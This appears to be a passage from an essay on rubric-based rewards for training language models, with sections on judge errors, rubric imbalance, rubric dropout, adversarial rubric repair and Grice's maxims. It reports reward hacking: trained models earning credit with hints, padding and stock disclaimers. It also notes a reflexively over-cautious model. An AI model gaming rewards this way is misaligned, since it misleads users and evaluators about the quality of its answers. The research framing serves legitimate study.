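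The medical models' scores on HealthBench followed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The decline was not visible in the scores GPT-4o-mini gave, which were still high at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models classify 53,447 wrong credits, and found three recurring errors. The examples are invented and use the ibuprofen question.

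- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** A criterion requires the answer both to recommend food and to name the main side effect, and the judge accepts an answer that does only one of these.
- **Reading in something unstated (34.6%).** A criterion requires a warning for people who have had an ulcer. The answer says only that ibuprofen can be hard on a sensitive stomach, and the judge infers the rest.
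- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** A criterion requires the answer to name an irritated stomach, and the judge accepts a general remark about side effects.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the shares were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training.

Grice's hearers routinely infer things that the speaker hasn't stated. For example, a driver who is out of petrol and hears that there is a garage round the corner infers that it is open. A judge who reads a model's answer this way will accept hints as statements. Training then favours hints, since they earn the same reward as statements and may be easier to produce.

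The panel's verdicts can be wrong. When medical and science experts judged a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched their verdicts about as well as the panel members did. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the 15–28% of new credits that it rejected. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, so its much higher rejection rates are harder to attribute to panel mistakes.

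### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

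Without the rubrics, the panel rated the answers on a seven-point scale. (The changes come from unrounded scores.)

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

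Mahmoud and colleagues don't discuss Grice, but the criteria in their table closely match his maxims. Training made the model better at following the first maxim of Quantity, to give enough information, but worse at following the others. The fall in conciseness relates to both Manner and the second maxim of Quantity. Relevance corresponds to Relation, and factual correctness to Quality.

Even the gain in completeness is only partly an improvement by Grice's standard. The panel gave full marks for covering "all relevant topics thoroughly", whereas Grice asked for as much information as the exchange requires. The time of last admission was relevant to opening hours but of no use to the caller who only wanted to collect an order from the museum shop. If the trained model adds many such facts, a judge may rate its answers as more complete even though they contain more than the person needed.

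The judges without the rubrics also had criteria to follow, so their judgment wasn't purely holistic. They were told to score the five qualities before giving an overall mark, pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That last rule is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the trained model wrote. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original.

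The way the judges scored correctness can also put longer answers at a disadvantage. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's (about 5,800 characters compared with 2,100) and contained more factual claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error on average, and an answer with 30 has three. Under the panel's instructions, the two extra errors lower the correctness score from 5 to 3.

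The researchers' figures fit this explanation. As training went on, answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was no higher (−0.01). The model may have made more false claims because it made more claims overall, not because it became less accurate. The extra false claims still matter, because the true claims around them don't help a patient who acts on a false one.

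*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used criteria that physicians had agreed on, and its models also gained coverage and lost appropriateness when trained on a plain sum. The wording of the panel's instructions therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Why rubrics encourage longer answers

The proposed cause is that rubrics mostly reward a model for what it includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions. *Presence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%.

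| Criteria | Share of weight | Met by original | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include facts or topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Include safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Avoid faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The problem is clearest in safety advice. The trained model met far more of the safety criteria, for example by advising people to consult a doctor, but the panel's safety score fell slightly. A standard disclaimer can meet such a criterion without making the rest of the advice safer.

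The 90.2% is probably somewhat too high, because it includes all the style criteria. One of these requires clear language without jargon, which a writer achieves largely by leaving things out. Without the style criteria, the share is still 79%.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would answer the question. The rubric requires a brief, direct statement of the age range, without unrelated details, but it also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice. A model that gives only the age range, as Grice would recommend, will fail most of these criteria.

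It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every fault it should avoid. Someone who writes a rubric for the ibuprofen question can take the few necessary facts from a good answer. But an answer can go wrong in too many ways to list, such as giving the wrong dose, inventing a study, or burying the advice under a history of the drug. The rubric writer has to guess which faults a particular model will produce, and the model's habits change during training.

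The writer could instead use one broad criterion, such as "contains no false statements". The judge would then have to check every claim in the answer, which loses the simplicity that made separate criteria attractive. And because the verdict is yes or no, only the first error lowers the reward. For example, a rubric might award one point for each of nine facts and one point for meeting this criterion. Suppose a possible extra sentence has a 20% chance of supplying one of the missing facts and a 20% chance of being false. Adding it leaves the expected reward unchanged if the answer has no errors so far, but can only raise the reward if the answer already contains one. The original medical model met only 36% of the criteria about verified correctness, so for many of its answers, further errors would not have lowered the reward under this criterion.

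Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about pitfalls from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model can't easily anticipate the most important mistakes, so the pitfall criteria it writes penalise the wrong things. But HealthBench is a poor test of such criteria, because about three-quarters of the weight in its own rubrics is for including things. A model could become much more long-winded without losing many points.

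Rubrics seem to work better when the rubric writer can see bad answers first. Viswanathan and colleagues compared their checklists, which were based on answers of varying quality, with checklists that a model wrote from the instruction alone. Training on the instruction-only checklists led to lower scores on both FollowBench (72.8 vs. 75.3) and IFEval (76.9 vs. 78.6), and the IFEval score was slightly worse than with no training.

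#### How strong is the evidence about the cause?

The link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is a correlation. Meeting those criteria correlated with longer answers (0.53), while avoiding faults did not correlate with length. This pattern is expected if the rubric's balance caused the problem, but training could also lengthen answers for other reasons. Mahmoud and colleagues say the next step is to change the balance directly, for example by giving faults more weight or adding criteria for particular faults.

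They also tested the trained medical model on HealthBench questions, where its answers lengthened less (from about 2,100 characters to 3,400) and its overall score fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They point out that HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults. This may explain why judges with and without the rubrics agreed more often there, but not why the answers declined less, because the model had trained on the original, unbalanced rubrics in both cases. The different questions are a more likely reason for the smaller decline.

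The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They studied the rubric's omissions only with the 7-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the assistants most people use. A larger model might make fewer errors in the facts it adds, but it would have the same incentive to add them. Only language models judged the finished answers, and no patients or doctors compared the trained model's answers with the original's.

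### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

A more accurate training judge solves part of the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B greatly reduced wrongly awarded credit. It also reduced the loss of overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without the rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But GPT-5.4 still preferred the original model in all four cases. Even in the closest case, science with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons. The stronger judge limits the loss of the neglected qualities but doesn't restore them, because it can enforce only what the rubric contains.

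Developers can also stop training before the damage is done, if they know when. Paying three leading models to check every stage is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a signal that comes from the trained model itself. They let the model read the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

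The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write what it would write if it could see the criteria. In all four main experiments, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score.

This signal shows when the training judge has become unreliable, but not what the rubric omits, because it measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

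In the same experiment, the original medical model earned 75% of the available points from the panel when given the rubric and 25% without it. Training with GPT-4o-mini raised the score without the rubric to 38% at most. The model could already write most of what the criteria required. It mainly lacked information about which facts the rubric's writer considered necessary.

### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly dropping about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, before calculating the reward. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns points only some of the time. The method scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

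On average, dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers score best. It adds noise, and it adds more when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. If each criterion has a chance f of being dropped, then

variance = f(1 − f) × (l₁² + l₂² + … + lₙ²)

where l is how many points the answer is ahead of the average answer on each criterion. With f at 50%, an answer that is 6 points ahead on one criterion has a variance of 9. An answer that is 1 point ahead on each of six criteria has the same total lead but a variance of only 1.5. Training should therefore learn more slowly from a single trick than from a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't proved that it explains their results.

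They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to separate test questions. The table gives the models' average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
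| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly large, but those in medicine could be due to chance. The researchers ran the 4B medical experiment with 50% dropout twice, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. That difference is bigger than any medical gain in the table.

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In science, the 8B model peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and fell to about 46 by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and fell to about 53. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have done nearly as well without dropout.

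A second version, block dropout, drops similar criteria together. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped separately, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so the model usually gets credit for meeting the requirement. If they are dropped as a block, all three disappear half the time. Block dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the researchers' main comparison. But the largest gain came from the later of two pairs of runs, and ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair.

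Neither version changes the rubric's emphasis. Random dropping removes criteria about what to include and criteria about faults to avoid at the same rate, so a rubric with 90% of its weight on what to include keeps roughly that balance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded against rubrics, so its scores don't measure whether the answers became more concise or relevant in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

### Telling the best answers apart

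Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward needs to be most accurate for the best answers. In a standard model of this kind of training, the chance of each answer is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward r:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. Suppose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2. After training, the highest-reward tenth of answers will make up about 40% of what the model writes, and the lowest-reward tenth less than 0.5%. An error in the reward that mixes up excellent and good answers therefore affects much of the model's output, while one that mixes up two terrible answers hardly matters.

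To make rubrics better at separating the best answers, the researchers collected answers from strong models, found the two that scored highest under the current rubric, and had GPT-4.1 add or revise criteria to distinguish them. They repeated this several times. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for saying that the patient needed an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis.

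They then trained Qwen3 8B Base and compared its answers with those of the finished Qwen3 8B model. With the initial rubrics, the newly trained model won 21.7% of comparisons on medical questions and 37.2% on financial ones. With rubrics refined on varied, high-quality answers, it won 34.4% and 49.6%. Its HealthBench score also rose, from 30.0% to 35.1%.

Even the refined rubrics were unreliable among good answers. Given two answers from the stronger Qwen3 8B, they gave the higher score to the one GPT-4.1 preferred 47.9% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the initial rubrics. Ties counted as wrong, so a result below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. In longer training, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics improved for longer before declining.

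The comparisons measured overall preference, so they are some evidence that the answers improved as a whole and didn't just meet more criteria. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that a mismatch between two models' preferences couldn't affect the results, but the answers may therefore suit GPT-4.1's preferences in particular.

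They didn't measure conciseness or relevance separately, and some of their refinements could make the imbalance worse. The criterion about the urgent scan, for example, gives an answer one more thing to include. In medicine, the most common refinement was to require an explicit statement or justification (16.7%), while new penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%. Comparing two weaker answers led to penalties more often than comparing two excellent ones, probably because weaker answers contain more faults. Rubric writers may therefore need examples of both to cover what an answer should include and what it should avoid.

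### Repairing a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for faults in a rubric by trying to cheat it. Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model write an answer that meets every criterion but is bad in some important way. For example, a rubric about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. If a second model confirms that the fault is serious, a third revises the rubric until the answer loses points. A reviewer then checks that the revision kept the valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds before training begins.

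The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers where one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model had written directly from the question gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, with ties counting as half. The figure was 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for rubrics made by the method in *Chasing the Tail*. Repair hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more criteria. The figure for repaired rubrics fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answer.

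They also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 everyday requests. The table shows how often one of them, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, won comparisons on AlpacaEval, with and without a statistical correction for answer length.

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written directly | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% |
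| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

The two more elaborate methods did about equally well without the correction, but RubricArmor did better with it, which suggests that less of its gain than the other's came from longer answers. This is the most encouraging result for the qualities that training tends to neglect, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues call it only "indirect evidence" that their method reduces reward hacking. They didn't score correctness or relevance separately, or check whether quality fell later in training.

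RubricArmor also depends on the attacking model finding the same weaknesses that the trained model would. The attacking model gets at most seven rounds per rubric, while the trained model writes many answers to each question and keeps changing as it learns. A rubric that was hard to cheat at the start may have gaps that only a later version of the model can exploit, which is one reason some developers rewrite rubrics during training.

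## How much of the context can a rubric contain?

When a rubric leaves out something important, the natural remedy is to add a more specific criterion. How well this works depends on what the rubric's writer can know. The writer can read the request, but often knows nothing about the person who sent it or why they want the answer. Most writers also finish the rubric before seeing any of the model's answers.

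### What the request reveals

Shan and Shao describe prompt-specific rubrics in terms of probability. A developer's general principles, such as being accurate and avoiding harm, make some rubrics more likely than others before anyone has seen a request. This starting distribution over rubrics, P(R), narrows to P(R | x) once a request x arrives. "Avoid harm" becomes a warning about stomach ulcers if the question is about ibuprofen, and a warning to turn off the power if it is about replacing a light switch. A rubric for a whole subject, such as medicine, falls between the general principles and a rubric for a single request.

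The notation comes from Bayesian statistics, but a real Bayesian calculation would also have to say how likely each request would be if a given rubric were the right one. Shan and Shao acknowledge that not every type of method does this. Methods that write a rubric for each prompt typically produce just one, with no measure of its uncertainty. The survey's formula would allow developers to average an answer's score over several plausible rubrics instead:

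reward = P(R₁ | x) × score under R₁ + P(R₂ | x) × score under R₂ + …

The caller who asked about a museum's opening hours might have wanted to see the exhibition or go to the shop, and a separate rubric could be written for each purpose. Someone writing a single rubric has to assume one purpose or require everything that a caller with either purpose might need.

Weng and colleagues write one rubric from the prompt alone and use it for every answer. A small model classifies the task, and GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for it. Another model identifies strict requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and writes short programs to check them. Weng and colleagues worry that separate criteria can miss how the parts of an answer work together, so a judge also gives each answer an overall mark from 0 to 10 without the rubric.

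They tested these parts with RewardBench v2, which measures how well a reward picks out the better answers, and WritingBench, which measures how well a small model writes after training on the reward. That model scored 50.4 on WritingBench before training.

| Reward | RewardBench v2 | Its questions with precise instructions | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 77.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
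| Overall mark | 80.0 | 61.8 | 53.2 |
| Both | 84.7 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Both, plus programs | 85.1 | 71.0 | 59.3 |

The overall mark was better than the rubric at picking answers, even when the prompt gave precise instructions, which a rubric ought to handle well. Combining the two helped a lot, so each must have caught mistakes that the other missed. In training, however, the rubric was much more useful than the overall mark, and adding the mark to the rubric gained only half a point. WritingBench also grades answers on criteria written for each prompt, which may favour a model trained on such criteria.

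A request often lacks information that a good answer needs, and a rubric can require the model to ask for it. For example, "context seeking" is one of the seven themes of OpenAI's HealthBench, and some of the criteria for that theme reward a model for finding out what it needs to know. In principle, this lets a rubric cover context that its writer doesn't have.

A model can easily appear to meet such criteria without meeting them. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) train models on HealthBench and describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking the question or giving a schedule, and the judge still gives it the credit.

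To test how common this kind of mistake is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited and had GPT-5.5 remove whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. Clearer wording may help, since a judge is more likely to credit a general remark under "considers the patient's location" than under "asks for the patient's location". But even a perfectly worded criterion fixes in advance whether asking is worthwhile. A patient who only wants a rough idea might prefer a typical schedule with a note that local advice differs.

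Fan and Yoon also adapt rubrics to the facts in a request. They write a second version of each prompt with one relevant fact changed, such as raising the patient's age from 40 to 60. They then label each criterion by whether it stays the same, requires something different, changes in weight or no longer applies. A model trained on both versions has to take the changed fact into account to score well on both. The method beat ordinary rubric training by 6 to 20 percentage points on questions about medical research and by about 3 points on the hard part of HealthBench. Because the method also makes judges check for evidence in the answer, the paired prompts may account for only part of the gain.

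### What the person leaves unsaid

People's reasons for preferring an answer varied by topic on Yahoo! Answers and in Chatbot Arena. A rubric can adapt to that because the topic is visible in the request. Adapting is harder when two people type the same words but need different things.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, collected 3,580 requests from five sets that developers use to test language models. Three models all classified 1,881 of the requests as needing more context. "Is coffee good for you?", for instance, doesn't reveal whether the person has high blood pressure. The researchers had models write follow-up questions with plausible answers. For someone planning five days in Switzerland, the questions were about budget, interests and travelling companions. People who checked a sample thought about three-quarters of the questions were important.

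Judges then compared answers from pairs of models, with or without this added context. The answers were the same in both cases, and the models had written them without the context. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, in the order of their names. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | Model judges, no context | Model judges, context | People, no context | People, context |
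|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47.4–47.1 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

Adding context changed the model judges' winner in all three pairs, although one pair had been almost level, but never changed the people's winner. People judged only 100 requests per pair, so their figures are rough. With context, model judges also almost stopped declaring ties, while people declared more in two of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges concentrate on whether an answer meets each stated condition. A person might see that one answer meets five conditions and the other six, and still find them equally useful.

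The people had to check each answer against every part of the context before choosing, so they weren't ignoring it. Turning a person's situation into a list of conditions can therefore change a model's verdict more than a human reader's. The situations were also invented, so the experiment shows that verdicts can depend on the reader, but it doesn't measure how often judges misjudge what real users need. The models date from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently.

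An answer that ignores the reader's situation still suits some readers better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's standard answers suited different audiences. It rated them best suited to people who knew the basics of the subject, lived in a Western culture and had a middle or high income, though human raters agreed only weakly to moderately with these ratings. A rubric written from the prompt alone could similarly favor certain readers without its writer having chosen them.

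People in the same circumstances may also want different things from an answer. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) of answers to creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons, but two other people who reviewed a sample of 50 found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases.

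GPT-4o read each pair of answers, without seeing which one the user had chosen, and suggested why someone might prefer each one. Jia and colleagues then checked whether the reasons for choosing the winners differed from the reasons for choosing the losers. A program sorted all the reasons into two groups by meaning, and the groups matched the winners and losers no better than chance. The same reasons favoured the winner in one comparison and the loser in another. For example, some users preferred long, detailed answers, while others preferred short, direct ones.

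These reasons are GPT-4o's guesses, and the users never confirmed them. The program may also have sorted the reasons by something irrelevant to people's choices, such as subject matter, and so missed a real difference. The analysis also doesn't separate differences between people from differences between requests, even though the same person may want a long bedtime story and a short birthday message.

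Still, a fixed list can't give length the right value for everyone in these data. A reward model that scored 84% on RewardBench v2 picked the user's choice only 69% of the time here. Jia and colleagues therefore let people state their own criteria and trained a small model to apply them. They ranked language models once for someone who likes long answers and once for someone who likes short ones, and the two rankings were nearly opposite (correlation −0.83). So a criterion can capture a personal preference well once the person has stated it, but most people who ask a chatbot a question don't state their preferences.

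### What only the answer reveals

The education researcher Royce Sadler thought that even a marker who knows the task and its purpose can't list every relevant criterion in advance. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), he argued that marking students' work against a fixed list can distort the grade. A teacher may think an essay is brilliant even though it earns only an ordinary mark on the criteria, or the reverse. The teacher could add whatever the list missed, but the next essay may succeed or fail for a reason that still isn't on the list.

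Sadler had earlier distinguished *manifest* criteria, which a marker consciously applies, from *latent* ones, which the marker doesn't consciously apply until something unusual in the work makes them relevant. For example, someone marking cover letters wouldn't think to list "doesn't insult the employer" as a criterion until they read a letter that was insulting. He preferred teachers to judge the work as a whole and then cite the criteria that explain the judgment.

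Developers can read a model's answers during training and change the rubric, which a teacher with a printed marking scheme cannot do.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the question of how to test for carbon dioxide to show why a rubric may need new criteria during training. The rubric's only criterion is to mention that limewater turns milky, so an answer that does this gets full marks even if it adds an unnecessary remark about when the white solid dissolves. At each training step, their method takes eight pairs of answers to a prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria. One was to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

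Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was trained on everyday requests with human-written rubrics, using several ways of adding criteria. The table shows how often the trained models won comparisons on AlpacaEval, with and without a correction for answer length.

| Criteria used in training | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
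| Plus a fixed general requirement | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous version) | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria raised the win rate by about 8 percentage points over the human-written rubrics, but by only 2 to 4 after the correction for length. The fixed rubrics on their own produced no gain after the correction, as one might expect if training on incomplete rubrics mainly makes answers longer. The general requirement, which Viswanathan and colleagues had used to keep answers direct and on topic, achieved almost the same corrected result as one of the two versions with new criteria. This requirement is the same for every prompt, but it lets the judge decide what is off topic.

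Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to search for information and write long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each question from the results of a web search. During training, it reads several of the model's reports on the same question and adds criteria for good or bad features that the rubric has missed. An added criterion can, for instance, penalise copying search results word for word to make citations look accurate. The system drops an added criterion if every report gets the same score on it, and keeps those whose scores vary most. Without the added criteria, the model's average score on three tests was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training went on.

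Shao and colleagues also compared three kinds of fixed rubric. They trained models on scientific questions for 500 steps, then tested them on scientific literature reviews and three other sets of questions.

| Rubric | Literature reviews | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| Written for each question from memory | 83.2 | 46.3 |
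| Written for each question after a search | 82.8 | 48.0 |

Rubrics written for each question did better than a general one on the literature reviews, which resembled the training questions. On the other tests, all three kinds of rubric lowered the average score, but the search-based ones lowered it least, so access to outside facts seems to have mattered there.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only the criteria that have stopped being useful. If all eight of a model's answers to a prompt get full marks on a criterion, that criterion can't help training distinguish between them. A language model then writes up to three replacements based on differences between the answers. In one case involving video scripts, all eight scripts contained everything the user had requested, so the model replaced the criterion that checked for this with one about whether the ending explained the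 earlier events. One script scored zero on the new criterion because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

When each replacement described a flaw to avoid, the trained model's scripts averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics written for each prompt. Replacements that described a desirable quality raised the score by only 2.0 points. Three people compared each of 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority preferred the new method's script in 38 pairs and the other script in 13. These preferences support the main test's result, which relied on a model's scores.

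Specific criteria weren't always better, though. When Tian and colleagues used one fixed rubric for every script of the same type, such as live action, it averaged 72.8, slightly more than fixed rubrics for individual prompts. Changing the rubric didn't always help either. They adapted Shao and colleagues' method, which changes the rubric, to the same task, and it scored 70.4, less than a fixed rubric. This may be because the method keeps the criteria on which answers' scores vary most, and answers can differ a lot in ways that don't matter.

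### Is context just a matter of more criteria?

On one view, every failure so far is a missing or badly worded criterion. The rubric for the stent patient should have demanded a question, the one about coffee should have mentioned blood pressure, and the one for the ghost story should have covered the ending. Rezaei and colleagues give this view a mathematical form. They assume that the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of the listed criteria and some unlisted ones. Training on the listed criteria alone pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction, and the error has an upper limit:

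error ≤ S × (total weight of the unlisted criteria)

S depends on how strongly the model's outputs respond to training. Each true criterion added to the list lowers the limit, and if none are missing, the error is zero.

The practical case for this view is that somebody has to exercise judgment only once, when writing the rubric. An expert or a strong model can take time over it and look things up, and other people can inspect the result. A cheaper judge can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers. The gains from new criteria also weaken Sadler's objection, since a rubric can include a latent criterion once an answer has revealed it.

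But the proof assumes that value is a weighted sum, which the example of the two dangerous medicines calls into question. It also assumes that the new criteria are correct. In the limewater example, one answer includes the claim that the reaction "is specific to CO2", and Rezaei and colleagues present this as a merit that the rubric overlooks. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this claim would reward a mistake. They instruct o3-mini to base new criteria on what the answers contain and not on its own knowledge, which stops it from inventing requirements, but it can still adopt the answers' errors.

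The opposing view is that choosing the criteria already requires the judgment the rubric was meant to replace. A model has to understand what makes a script good to notice that its ending matters more than the length of its title. If the model can do that when writing the rubric, it is already judging the answers, and the rubric records the result.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) support part of this view in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend Grice's maxims as norms for AI models but argue that what it takes to satisfy a maxim varies with the context. A scientific paper has to back up nearly every claim, a school textbook may simplify, and scientists planning research together may exchange untested hunches. Even in formal science, how much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who demands very strong proof before calling a chemical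 toxic protects its producers from false alarms but exposes consumers to more chemicals that really are toxic.

Someone who favours more specific criteria could reply by writing separate rubrics for papers, textbooks and planning meetings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do some of this by describing separate ideals for scientific, democratic and creative conversation. In politics, they emphasise civility, but they add that standards of civility differ between cultures and periods, and that some societies have used them to enforce deference. To decide which standards a model should follow, somebody has to ask what civility is for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think that existing norms alone can't settle how much each scientific value should count in a particular use of AI.

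The right weights also depend on context. In the question about getting to campus, knowing that the person is late would justify giving more weight to a short answer with one recommendation, so context can supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators state any assumptions they make about such trade-offs. They tested such assumptions on a collection of human ratings by limiting how much one criterion could outweigh another. The limits settled an extra 2.5% of comparisons, but the results disagreed with people's overall preferences in 3.9% of these, compared with 0.9% of comparisons where one answer was at least as good on every criterion.

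The two views conflict less than they first seem to. A detailed rubric can preserve a good judgment and let a weaker judge reuse it, as long as new answers differ only in ways its writer considered. Training keeps producing answers that differ in other ways, so developers have to repeat the judgment. The methods that rewrite rubrics during training do this, so they support both views.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI describe helpfulness

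Both companies have published long documents about how their models should behave. These documents are much closer to Shan and Shao's general principles than to a rubric for one prompt, and they differ in how much they rely on rules versus judgment.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, being helpful means considering what people want right now, their deeper goals, and the unstated standards an answer should meet, not just following instructions or pleasing the user. It also means respecting people's right to make their own decisions and caring about their long-term wellbeing. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments. A programmer who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other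 bugs but needn't fix them.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for users to talk a model out of, but they can't anticipate every situation. Its constitution gives the example of a model that always recommends professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that such a model might learn to care more about protecting itself than helping. A rubric that rewards every mention of a doctor could have a similar effect. Anthropic therefore keeps absolute rules for a few cases where a mistake would be extremely serious, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

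The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give more space to rules about whose instructions count. They set out a "chain of command", with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. Below these are guidelines, which set default behaviour that the context can override. Helping people largely means following the instructions that apply, but the model should consider the intention behind them as well as the wording. If a request is unclear, the model can state its assumptions or ask a question, depending on how serious a wrong guess would be. Many sections include sample conversations with better and worse replies, which convey standards that would be hard to put into a rule.

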